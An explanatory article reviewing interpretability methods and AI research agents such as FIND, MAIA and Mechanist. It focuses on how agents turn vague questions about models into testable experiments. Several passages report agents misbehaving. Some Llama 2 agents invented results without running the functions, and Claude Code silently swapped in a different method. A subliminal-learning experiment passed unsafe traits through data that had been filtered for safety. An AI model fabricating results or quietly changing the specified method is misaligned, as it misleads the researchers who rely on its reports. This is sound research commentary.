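# Can AI Research Agents Turn Interpretability Questions into Workable Experiments?

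## Interpretability questions, experiments and research agents

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers that make up a network, and nobody can read a mechanism directly off those numbers. Much of the interest in interpretability comes from AI safety. Testing a model's outputs covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, whereas understanding the mechanism might show how the model would act on other inputs, or whether its outputs conceal something.

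Interpretability research is experimental and slow. A researcher starts with a question, often a vague one, and has to break it into hypotheses, predictions, experiments and rules for deciding between the hypotheses, a step called decomposition. Since 2023, researchers have tried handing parts of the work to research agents, which are language models that plan, write and run code, read the results and decide what to do next. The software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a workflow is called its scaffold.

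### Inside a language model

Most current interpretability research studies transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$

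Here $h_{\ell}$ is the running total after layer $\ell$. Researchers call this total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. The model's activations are all the intermediate numbers it computes, which change with every input.

Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position it forms a query, compares it with the keys at that position and every earlier one, and copies information (the value) from positions where the query and key match well. An MLP layer transforms the information at one position at a time. MLP layers also seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a specific behaviour.

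The smallest unit inside an MLP layer is the neuron, a single number that changes with the input. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to explain, so researchers often look for directions in the activations, meaning particular combinations of many numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of such directions. It is trained to rebuild the model's activations accurately while using only a few dictionary entries at a time. Each entry, called an SAE feature, often matches a recognisable concept, but Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

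### Observing and intervening

Some methods only observe the model. The logit lens takes the activations $h_{\ell}$ partway through the model and computes $\text{logits}_{\ell} = W_U h_{\ell}$, where $W_U$ is the matrix that normally acts after the last layer. This shows which token the model would predict if computation stopped there. An attention pattern is the table of weights that a head assigns to earlier tokens. Both methods take little compute and give suggestive evidence, but not causal evidence, because an activation can contain information that no later layer uses, and a head can put weight on a word without affecting the answer.

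Causal evidence requires changing something inside the model and measuring what happens. Ablation removes a component, either by setting its output to zero or by replacing the output with its average. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces a component's output with the output it gave on a different input, and records the change in some measure $M$ of performance:

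$\text{effect} = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{patched run})$

If the two inputs differ in only one way, a large effect links the component to that difference. Steering adds a direction $v$ to the activations $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often compute $v$ by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set, such as prompts a model refuses and prompts it answers.

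These interventions also have weaknesses. A model's behavior may not change after an ablation because another component compensates, so a null result does not show that the ablated component played no role. Steering along one direction can make a model refuse more or less often, but the model may encode refusal in other places too, and the added direction may disturb several features at once. A successful intervention shows that a component or direction influences the behavior, but it takes more work to show the whole mechanism.

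### A worked example: indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, identifies the indirect object of a sentence. For example, a sentence that opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". To make this question testable, they measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They had also picked a task that a simple procedure can solve: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. If GPT-2 small does something similar, some heads should detect the repetition, others should suppress the repeated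 name, and others should copy the remaining name.

Their contrasting input for the patching used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so it had no right answer. Their technique, path patching, is a narrower form of activation patching that replaces only what one head sends to one chosen destination. A large fall in the logit difference means that the route between them carried information the task needs. They started at the output and worked backwards.

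When the authors patched paths to the logits, three heads in layers 9 and 10 stood out. On average, 59% of their attention fell on "Mary", which suggested that they find the right name and copy it. To check the copying, the authors passed name tokens through each head's weights. The same name appeared among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These three are the name mover heads. Patching two other late heads raised the logit difference. These heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, so the authors called them negative name mover heads and guessed that they limit the model's confidence in case it is wrong.

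Why do the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John"? Patching the routes into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8 that mattered. Patching all four together shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John", so these S-inhibition heads (S for subject) normally steer attention away from the repeated name.

The S-inhibition heads depend on other heads to identify that name. Patching the paths into their values turned up four more heads, all acting at the second "John". Two are duplicate token heads, which attend back to the first "John". The other two attend to the word just after it, as induction heads do. Induction heads detect that a sequence is recurring, and they rely on previous token heads, which were found by patching into the induction heads' keys. A further test showed that these four heads mostly pass on the position of the repeated name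 rather than the name itself. Altering the position signal produced at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but keeping the position produced less than 8%.

The seventh group, the backup name mover heads, was a surprise. Ablating all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads started doing the same job. Anyone relying on ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

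The finished circuit has 26 heads. With every head outside it ablated, GPT-2 small keeps 87% of its logit difference. In a harsher test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the effects. The effects were similar when they removed heads at random or a whole group at a time, but a deliberate search for bad cases found sets of heads where the gap reached 3.09, nearly the size of the original logit difference. They also left the MLP layers unexplained, although ablating all of them after the first destroys the model's ability to do the task. They correctly predicted that if the model works by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well would cause more errors. In such sentences, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time instead of 0.7%, while adding an extra "John" did not hurt performance.

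The task remains a standard testbed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways and there are earlier findings for comparison. The circuit is now so well known that GPT-5 can describe it from memory, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) documents.

### Four kinds of question

Few interpretability questions are this well specified. The four kinds below are sorted by vagueness, meaning how much a researcher has to decide before any experiment can start. Three of them appear among the example queries for MAIA, an agent for studying vision models introduced in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024).

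One type of interpretability question is what a particular component does, such as unit 487 in layer 4 of CLIP, a model that links images and text. The component to study is already specified. The researcher chooses inputs, observes the component's response and proposes a description. Others can then score the description by how well it predicts the response to new inputs.

*Which feature represents this concept?* The researcher starts with a given concept and looks for where the model represents it, for example by asking which neurons in a layer respond to forested backgrounds. This requires choosing a layer, collecting examples with and without the concept, and deciding what counts as a match. Several features may match, since a model can represent one concept in more than one way.

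Someone who asks in which contexts a classifier fails to recognise labradors already has a symptom to investigate. An auditor who asks *What is wrong with this model?* suspects a hidden flaw of unknown type, and must decide where to look and with which tool without a symptom to start from. A search that finds nothing does not rule out a flaw, as Rott Shaham and colleagues caution: "Absence of evidence (from MAIA) is not evidence of absence."

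The question *How do models hold beliefs?* is broad and doesn't specify a component or measurable behaviour. A researcher has to define a belief in a neural network before running any experiments. It could be an answer that stays the same under rephrasing, or a direction in the activations that changes many related answers when the model is steered along it. Each definition leads to different experiments, which could give conflicting results.

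The broad question is the clearest case of an open-ended question, which has no preset metric and no known answer. The opposite extreme is the scored task, where a program can measure success with a fixed number. Automation began near this extreme, with single components.

### From one-shot explanations to agents

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 received pieces of text along with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. A model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the actual activations. The procedure required little enough human labour to cover all 307,200 neurons. In its announcement of the same title, OpenAI reported over 1,000 explanations with a score of at least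 0.8, roughly one in 300, and acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4 did worse than humans.

A deeper limit of the design was that each explanation described only a correlation between text and activation, not what the neuron did to the rest of the model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations by checking whether neurons fired on all of the text described and no other text, and by intervening on the neurons. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect to support them. GPT-4 had also worked in a single pass, so it could not try inputs that might prove it wrong.

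*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests an automated interpretability agent, a language model that experiments on a function it cannot look inside. The agent picks inputs, sees the outputs and revises its hypothesis until it can describe the function. Because nobody knows the true description of most real neurons, *FIND* uses a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions whose workings are known. Some are numerical formulas, some edit strings of letters, and some imitate neurons that respond to a concept. Many have a built-in irregularity, such as mapping countries to capitals except in South America.

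In one run with GPT-4, the agent began with everyday words and found that only "car" scored high, at 0.98. It then tried other vehicles. "Bus" also scored 0.98, "bicycle" scored 0.41, and "airplane" and "boat" scored almost zero. After a last round with motorcycles, helicopters and submarines, the agent concluded that the function detects ground transport. The correct concept was road transport. "Train" had scored only 0.13, which pointed to road rather than ground transport, but the agent did not follow this up.

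That miss is typical of the results. The GPT-4 agent, the best of those tested, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Agents built on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse, and Llama 2 often invented outputs without running the function. Tamar Rott Shaham, quoted in MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, attributed the overlooked details to too little sampling in the irregular regions.

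The freedom to experiment did not always help, either. The authors compared the agent with a one-shot baseline, a language model that explains a fixed set of results in a single pass with no experiments of its own. They scored each description by whether another model could use it to pick the right example out of three:

| GPT-4 set-up | Functions that detect a concept | Functions that map facts (country to capital) |
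|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing all its own inputs | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| One-shot baseline with supplied examples | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Agent starting from supplied examples | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The baseline had a considerable advantage because the supplied examples came from a human-compiled list, and two in every ten were relevant to the function. The agent was often better at reasoning about results than at choosing what to test. On its own, it tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders or to *The New York Times*.

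In 2024, MAIA extended the approach from artificial functions to real vision models and gave the agent better tools. It ran on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It could retrieve the 15 images from a large dataset that activated a neuron most strongly, generate new images from a text prompt, and edit one thing in an image, for example adding antelope horns to a horse. Rott Shaham and colleagues had it describe 100 neurons in each of three networks. They judged each description by whether it could be used to pick out, from a pool of new image prompts, those that would activate the neuron strongly. MAIA's descriptions beat those of MILAN, an earlier one-shot labelling method, and often matched those of human experts who had the same tools. On artificial neurons with a known answer, human judges preferred MAIA's label to the expert's in 53% of comparisons, which is close to a tie.

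"A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent" also tests MAIA on a task closer to finding out what is wrong with a model. A dog-breed classifier had learned to rely on backgrounds because each breed appeared in a particular setting in its training images. MAIA examined 50 of the classifier's neurons and kept 22 that seemed to respond to the dog whatever the background. A new classifier using only those 22 scored 83.7% on images that paired breeds with different backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original and 75.7% for one using 22 neurons picked by a standard statistical method. This is better evidence than a good neuron label, because the agent's conclusions improved the classifier's accuracy. But the researchers had already identified the flaw and chosen the neurons to inspect.

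MAIA still needed supervision. It drew conclusions from small samples and tended to confirm its existing hypotheses. As a partial remedy, it could have a new instance of GPT-4V describe an image without access to the earlier experiments. Its image editor was also unreliable. When told to remove an object, the editor sometimes left it in or removed the wrong one, so MAIA could draw conclusions from an edit that had not been made as requested.

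Later agents still use MAIA's design, though GPT-4V is now several generations old. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, builds on MAIA's interface, and can reuse variables from one experiment in the next. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent to label SAE features and neurons in vision models, with instructions to conclude after 25 rounds.

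### A "dream problem" for agents

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025), who works on automating this research, called the field a "dream problem" for agents and gave three reasons. First, most experiments need only a model and some computing power, so an agent does not have to wait for a laboratory. Second, many claims are causally testable. If an agent says that a head copies names, anyone can test the claim by ablating the head. Third, researchers have already written toolkits for the common methods, so the agent does not have to build everything from scratch.

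The argument is strongest for questions like the one about Mary and John. The measure there was obvious, and ablation would not have changed its value if the hypothesis had been wrong. Ablation can't test a claim about beliefs until somebody has decided which behaviour it should change, and no toolkit makes that decision. When experiments are easy to run, it is also easy to produce many results that nobody has checked. Tan himself said in November 2025 that general-purpose agents such as Claude Code would already look for a circuit when told to, and that the bottleneck had moved to reviewing their work and knowing when to trust it.

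## Turning a broad topic into testable hypotheses

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had agents decide what a claim about a model should predict. Their system, also called Mechanist and released in August 2026, takes a topic from a user, proposes hypotheses about how a model works, runs experiments, checks the results and revises what fails. One of its case studies is about belief, a very broad topic.

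### How Mechanist divides the work

An orchestrator reads the user's objective and resource limits, starts four agents one after another, and checks that each has produced the required files. The agents don't share a conversation. Each sees only the proposals, experimental plans, results and verification records that earlier agents left in the workspace. A separate memory carries findings, unresolved questions and unexplored directions from one round of research to the next.

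The hypothesis agent forms hypotheses about whether a behaviour exists, what mechanism produces it, and how someone could use that mechanism. The experiment agent turns each hypothesis into a plan that names the data, models, methods and metrics. It runs a small sanity check, then the full experiment. The verification agent checks that the data and metrics are sound and that every reported result traces back to an experiment that finished. If the evidence supports the hypothesis, this agent also tests whether the conclusion holds with a different method, dataset or model, and the run ends if it does.

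Anything else goes to the iteration agent, which reads the verification record and an independent review by GPT-5.4. It sends a faulty hypothesis back to the hypothesis agent and a faulty experiment back to the experiment agent. The loop continues until the conclusions hold up or the revision budget runs out.

Deciding where to send the work back is hard because a false hypothesis and a bad experiment can both lead to a missing effect. In the study of Mary and John, for example, backup heads hid most of the effect of ablating the name movers. An agent that rejected the hypothesis at that point would have been wrong. Wang and colleagues do not report how often their iteration agent sends the work to the right place. Claude Opus 4.7 powered all four agents in the case studies, so the GPT-5.4 review was the only check by a different model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models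 since.

The agents use two knowledge graphs. The first covers about 13,000 interpretability papers and blog posts, sorted by topic, setting and method. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, extracted these labels along with each document's stated findings and limitations. Three people checked 100 random records and put their accuracy above 90%. The second graph covers 43 million papers in 26 fields. When asked whether language and reasoning are separable in language models, the system searches the first graph for work on reasoning circuits and the second for neuroscience on whether the brain's language network is distinct from the network it uses for demanding tasks in general. The system treats combinations of method and topic that few papers cover as candidate research directions.

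The other resource is a library of 32 methods with working code. Each comes with instructions that cover its inputs and parameters, common ways it fails and what to try next. The library separates methods that screen for candidates from methods that test them. For example, ranking components by the size of their activations takes little compute but gives only correlational evidence, so the instructions describe it as a first pass before an intervention.

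The *AutoInterp Agent Framework*, an open-source project that its developers describe as being in "very early stages", has a simpler sequence. A question writer proposes several empirical questions, and a prioritizer keeps one based on feasibility, importance and relevance to the request. If the user supplies no topic, the software can pick three papers from a citation graph of 563 and have an agent read them for ideas. Another agent then plans, codes, runs and evaluates the analysis, and further agents draw the figures, write the report and review it. A full run takes about two hours. When the reviewing agent asks for revisions, its recommendations go to the analysis agent, which can improve the experiments but not change the question. A badly framed question therefore stays that way unless a user turns on the interactive mode and rewrites it. Mechanist can return to its hypothesis agent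 in this case.

### From "belief" to three kinds of query

The belief study begins by narrowing the word. Wang and colleagues define a belief as a model's internal representation, or expressed acceptance, of a proposition as true, and they disclaim any suggestion of consciousness. The experiments are narrower still. They test whether a model can keep a fact apart from a belief that the prompt attributes to somebody:

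| Query type | What the prompt states first | What it asks | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | Nothing | Where the 2026 World Cup final is held | New Jersey |
| Personal belief | James believes it is in Los Angeles | Where it is held in reality | New Jersey |
| Attributed belief | James believes it is in Los Angeles | Where James thinks it is held | Los Angeles |

"Personal belief" is a confusing label, since the query is about the fact and not about James. The model is meant to give the correct fact even when someone in the text disagrees.

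Most of the decomposition happens in this step. Unlike "How do models hold beliefs?", all three queries have known answers, and a program can score them. The drawback is that the study now tests how a model handles disagreement between its knowledge and its prompt. It no longer tests whether the model has stable convictions of its own across many contexts, which is what some people would want to know.

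The hypothesis was that errors arise because the computations for the fact and the reported belief interfere with each other. If so, the two tasks should depend on different components, and removing the components for one task should damage that task and spare the other. To test this, Mechanist built 227 pairs of a fact and a false alternative, covering colours, taxonomy, geography, mathematics and general knowledge. Each pair gave one world-knowledge query and three queries for each belief type, one each with "I", James and Mary as the believer. The model gets an item right if it assigns the correct completion a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

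Mechanist worked mainly on Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. To find candidate heads it computed a Fisher score for every parameter $\theta_i$:

$F_i = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,g) \in D} \left( \frac{\partial s(g \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2$

Here $D$ is the set of queries of one type, $x$ is a prompt, $g$ is the correct completion, and $s(g \mid x)$ is the model's log-probability for that completion. A parameter scores high when a small change to it would change the log-probability a lot. Mechanist combined the scores within each attention head, ranked the heads separately for each query type, and dropped those that also ranked high for world knowledge.

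A ranking like this only suggests where to look. The causal test was to set the output of the chosen heads to zero. In Pythia-1B, the top head for attributed belief was L4.H1, meaning head 1 in layer 4, and three other heads were among the highest-ranked for personal belief:

| Heads set to zero | Attributed-belief accuracy | Personal-belief accuracy | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
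| None | 0.86 | 0.78 | 7.96 |
| L4.H1 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 8.05 |
| L9.H1, L7.H5 and L12.H1 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 8.23 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the small rises mean the ablations did little general damage. Zeroing random heads also had little effect.

Mechanist had an explicit rule for what counts as a localized mechanism. Ablation must cut accuracy on the target task by at least 0.30, and the drop must be two standard deviations above the average from 20 controls that each zero the same number of random heads. The other belief task and world knowledge may each lose no more than 0.10, and perplexity may rise by no more than 5%. A rule of this kind can return a negative result, as it did for Pythia-410M. That model scored 0.461 on attributed belief, below chance, and the study lists it as having "no clean localization".

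The results fit the hypothesis of two separate computations, but they also fit a simpler explanation based on copying. In an attributed-belief query, the right answer is the place named in the previous sentence, so a model can copy it without representing James at all. In a personal-belief query, copying gives the wrong answer. With the three personal-belief heads removed, Pythia-1B scores 1.00 on the first task and 0.21 on the second, much as a model would if it usually repeated the last place named. L4.H1 might then be a copying head, and the other three might suppress copying. One could check by zeroing L4.H1 on text that repeats a statement with no believer in it, a control that Wang and colleagues do not report. The small change in perplexity is some evidence against a general copying head, though other heads may compensate for its loss on ordinary text.

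Mechanist also repeated the ablations on copies of Pythia-1B saved during training. Accuracy on attributed belief was high after 2,000 steps, while accuracy on personal belief improved slowly over the remaining 141,000. On both tasks, the damage from masking the heads grew roughly in step with the model's ability. This is good evidence that the heads matter to both tasks throughout training, but it does not distinguish belief from copying, because copying would presumably also develop early.

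In the larger Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B (OLMo is another open model family), attributed belief still depended on a single head, but personal belief depended on 25 heads in each model. Mechanist could test only the behaviour of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since their weights are not public. On a harder multiple-choice version of the test, they were almost perfect on the facts but scored 0.49, 0.55 and 0.69 on attributed belief. The failure therefore also occurs in large models, although nobody knows whether comparable heads cause it there.

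### Steering with the belief heads

If the heads do what the hypothesis says, strengthening them should correct errors. Mechanist trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognise which type of query the model is processing. It then multiplied the output of the matching heads by

$\alpha = 1 + p\,(\alpha_{\max} - 1)$

where $p$ is the probe's confidence in that query type and $\alpha_{\max}$ is the largest amplification allowed. If the probe gave world knowledge a probability above one half, the model ran unchanged. The test used 149 new propositions, most of them from subjects such as medicine and chemistry that the probe had not seen in training. For comparison, a second set-up left the heads alone and added a hint to the prompt about whether to answer with the fact or the belief.

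| Model | Net gain from amplifying heads | Net gain from a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 15.3 points | 1.6 points |
| Pythia-1B | 8.8 points | 3.1 points |
| Pythia-2.8B | 3.5 points | 0.1 points |

The intervention broke at most 1.4% of the answers that had been right. The gains on this test are real, but they shrink quickly as models get larger. This may be partly because larger models make fewer errors to correct. Pythia-2.8B, for example, already scored 0.994 on personal belief in the first dataset. The biggest gain came in Pythia-410M, the model with no clean localization. Steering can evidently help without a well-isolated mechanism, so the 15.3-point gain is little evidence of whether the theory is right. The hint was also a weak baseline, because the Pythia models had not been trained to follow instructions.

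The wording of the queries is another limit. The belief templates that Wang and colleagues print use two verbs, "believes" and "thinks". *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested 18 expressions on ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. In each test, a user stated a belief and then asked whether he or she held it, so the right answer was always yes. With "believe", the models were 28 points more accurate when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate when the claim was false.

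Telling the models not to check the facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four verbs of positive belief. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can do the task but tend to answer whether the claim is true instead. Their models follow instructions and Pythia does not, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Still, a theory of belief drawn from two verbs needs testing on others. Mechanist's verification agent varies methods, datasets and models, but these checks could easily miss a result that depends on phrasing.

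### How much of the belief study was new

Both the failure that started the study and the idea of belief heads had appeared in earlier work. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) documented that GPT-4o and other models have trouble acknowledging a user's belief when it conflicts with the facts. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on every attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct while it read short stories. In one story, a barista fills a jug with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, sometimes without the barista seeing. Many heads carried information about what was really in the jug, and the probes could also read the barista's belief from a smaller group in the middle layers, with over 80% accuracy. Steering the model along one of the directions identified in the paper doubled its accuracy on false-belief stories, from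 0.33 to 0.66.

The Mechanist paper does not cite this work, even though its graph contains 13,000 studies. It does add two useful things: ablations that separate the two tasks, and a history of the heads during training. But because its search missed such a close precedent, that search is a poor basis for judging novelty.

Human researchers have also broken belief down in a way that makes riskier predictions. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied stories in which two characters each fill a container with a different drink. Before intervening, they wrote down an algorithm the model might be using. In this algorithm, the model labels each character, object and drink as first or second, uses the question to retrieve the label of the right drink, and then uses that label to fetch the drink's name. Suppose the answer is coffee and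 the other drink in the story is beer. The researchers patch in activations from a second story, where the answer is tea and its position is the opposite of coffee's in the first. If the activations hold the drink's name, the model should switch to tea. If they hold only a label for its position, the model should say beer, which is the right answer to neither story.

In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, patching between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", and patching after layer 56 produced "tea". It is hard to think of another explanation that would have predicted both results. Mechanist's rank-and-ablate design could only show that certain heads matter more for one task than for the other, a result that several explanations would predict. The Mechanist paper does not cite this study.

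It is also unclear how much of the decomposition the agents did. Wang and colleagues credit Mechanist with defining the three query types, but elsewhere they write that research on human belief "motivated our distinction" between them. They promise to release the user's input for each result, but the paper does not include the request that began the belief study. If that request already mentioned false beliefs and world knowledge, the agents would have had much less to decide than if it mentioned only "belief".

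### Narrower starting points

The remaining case studies began closer to an experiment. One extends subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs never mention it. In the known demonstration, a model that prefers owls generates number sequences, and a second model trained on them comes to prefer owls too. Mechanist tested whether this still happens when the training data show the opposite of the trait, and when the test involves images. It trained a teacher model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only the answers that GPT-4o judged safe, and trained a student on those. The student chose unsafe options on 48.6% of questions that combined text and images, compared with 20.3% for the untrained model and 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher. In a second version, a teacher that preferred bananas produced pictures of other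 fruit. A student trained on those pictures drew bananas 25.6% of the time when asked for its favourite fruit, compared with about 2% for the controls.

Those are large effects with a sensible control, averaged over three training runs. The write-up is less careful. The teacher in the laboratory experiment is Qwen3.5-9B in the main text but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the appendix, which matters because the standard experiment starts teacher and student from the same model. This discrepancy remained in the paper despite a verification stage that traces results to their experiments.

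The other case study used Evo2, a model that writes DNA sequences. The goal was to produce more alpha helices, a common coil shape in proteins. Mechanist searched existing descriptions of Evo2's SAE features, found one associated with helices and steered the model with it. Predicted helical content rose from 43.8% to 56.6% across 900 sequences, while steering with a random feature gave 43.2%. Stronger steering raised the figure further but spoiled many of the sequences, so Mechanist stopped at the strongest setting that left them largely valid. The user had already supplied a measurable goal, so Mechanist only had to find a feature and tune the steering strength.

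### Grading hypotheses before anyone tests them

The team chose to present successes as its case studies. For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the same four broad requests, about knowledge, language, safety and science, to Mechanist, Claude Code and the AI Scientist, a system that automates research up to the finished paper. The safety request was: "Improve the safety of LLMs from a mechanistic interpretability perspective." Each system returned ten hypotheses per request, with experimental plans. All three ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so any difference should come from the scaffold.

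GPT-5.6 Sol then scored every hypothesis on three criteria, acting as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output. Novelty is whether the proposed mechanism or prediction differs in substance from existing work. Impact is how much it would help to know the answer. Testability is whether the hypothesis makes a specific prediction that a feasible experiment could prove wrong. The judge rated Mechanist's hypotheses highest on all three.

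A separate measure captured how widely the hypotheses ranged. Each system generated 140 hypotheses per domain, and a model trained on scientific papers turned each one into a list of numbers $\mathbf{h}_i$ that represents its meaning. Diversity is the average distance from the centre of the set:

$\mathbf{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{h}_i, \qquad D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{c} \rVert_2$

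Without the knowledge graph, Mechanist's hypotheses were less diverse, and their diversity levelled off sooner as it generated more. The graph seems to keep the agent from repeating the same few ideas. But $D$ doesn't measure quality, so an irrelevant hypothesis far from the centre raises it as much as a good one.

The scores for novelty, impact and testability are also weak evidence, since nobody carried out the plans as part of this comparison. *IdeaScientist* (2026) lists studies in which LLM judges disagree with one another, favour their own output or reward style. Self-preference should not matter much here, because Claude wrote all the hypotheses and a GPT model graded them. Style might still affect the scores if phrasing borrowed from 13,000 specialist papers makes a hypothesis sound more novel or precise than it is.

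Even expert reviewers can overrate a hypothesis before anyone runs the experiment. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out one idea about language models, without knowing whether a human expert or an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written it. Before execution, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the AI ideas at 6.0 out of 10 and that of the human ideas at 4.8. After execution, the AI ideas fell to 4.1 and the human ideas stayed at 4.8. That final difference was not statistically significant with so few projects, but the difference in how far the scores fell was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations behind Opus 4.8, and the gap between expected and actual effectiveness may well have narrowed.

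### Sixteen claims to reproduce

To measure execution, Wang and colleagues took 16 recent interpretability papers on nine topics and gave each system only the claim to be tested. The systems could not open the original paper or its code. Three human experts scored every attempt in four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the experts looked for | Mechanist's score |
|---|---|---|
| Data usage | Enough data, with training and test sets kept apart | 87.2% |
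| Experiment design | Suitable methods, real interventions for causal claims, controls | 83.3% |
| Experiment execution | No quiet switch to smaller datasets or fewer models; honest records | 92.2% |
| Result analysis | Sound statistics, traceable numbers, no fabrication | 86.5% |

Claude Code scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower than Mechanist, and the AI Scientist 31 to 38 points lower. The experts ranked Mechanist first in all nine topics. One of its largest leads over Claude Code was in safety, where it scored 67.4% against 48.2%. Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also ranked Mechanist first overall, but by smaller margins and in only five of the nine topics. However, the 16 papers were spread over nine topics, so most of these topic scores can rest on only one or two papers.

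The AI Scientist lost mainly because of practical problems. Missing software and unexpected file layouts used up its budget, and many runs ended with only a basic working pipeline. Claude Code handled such problems better but took methodological shortcuts. In one steering experiment it replaced the specified method with a more familiar one, and it used a fixed steering strength where Mechanist tuned the strength on separate data. A library of methods with instructions should prevent these kinds of mistakes, which makes the result believable.

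This result concerns a late stage of the work, though. A claim from a published paper already specifies what to look for, and the steering task evidently named the method too. The original researchers had already broken the topic down and established that there was something to find. An agent starting from "improve the safety of LLMs" has neither advantage.

The team that built Mechanist also ran the comparison, chose the 16 papers and wrote the scoring rules. It does not report whether the experts knew which system produced each attempt, or whether it removed the target papers from Mechanist's knowledge graph. The agreement between human and LLM graders makes a badly skewed result less likely, but they all used the same rules. The evidence that Mechanist can carry out experiments is fairly good, but the evidence that it turns vague questions into the right hypotheses consists only of an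 LLM judge's opinion and a few chosen examples.

Mechanist can run without supervision, but Wang and colleagues recommend that people set the research goals and evaluation criteria, because human involvement helps keep the findings reliable even though it limits automation. The belief study shows how the choice of criteria can change a conclusion. Zeroing the chosen heads in Pythia-1B cut accuracy by 0.52 on one task and 0.57 on the other, well above the required 0.30. If the required drop had been 0.60, the same results would have led to the conclusion that neither mechanism was localized.

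## Designing and running a test that could refute the hypothesis

Mechanist's belief study left open whether the heads it studied in Pythia track beliefs or just copy the last place named. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so it is hard to say which experiments would have led to the right answer. Khan, Kohli and colleagues avoided this problem in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026) by testing agents on small transformers whose mechanisms they already knew. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 circuits with 163 labelled components. The agent receives a circuit and a few examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and must work out what each component does.

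### Transformers with a known mechanism

The models started out as short programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to MLP layers and attention heads. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Their main example, frac_prevs, computes the running fraction of the token "x". Given c, x, a, it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3. At position $t$ the output is

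$f_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} b_i$

where $b_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is "x" and 0 otherwise. In the compiled model, one MLP layer computes $b_i$ at every position, and one attention head averages these values over the current and earlier positions.

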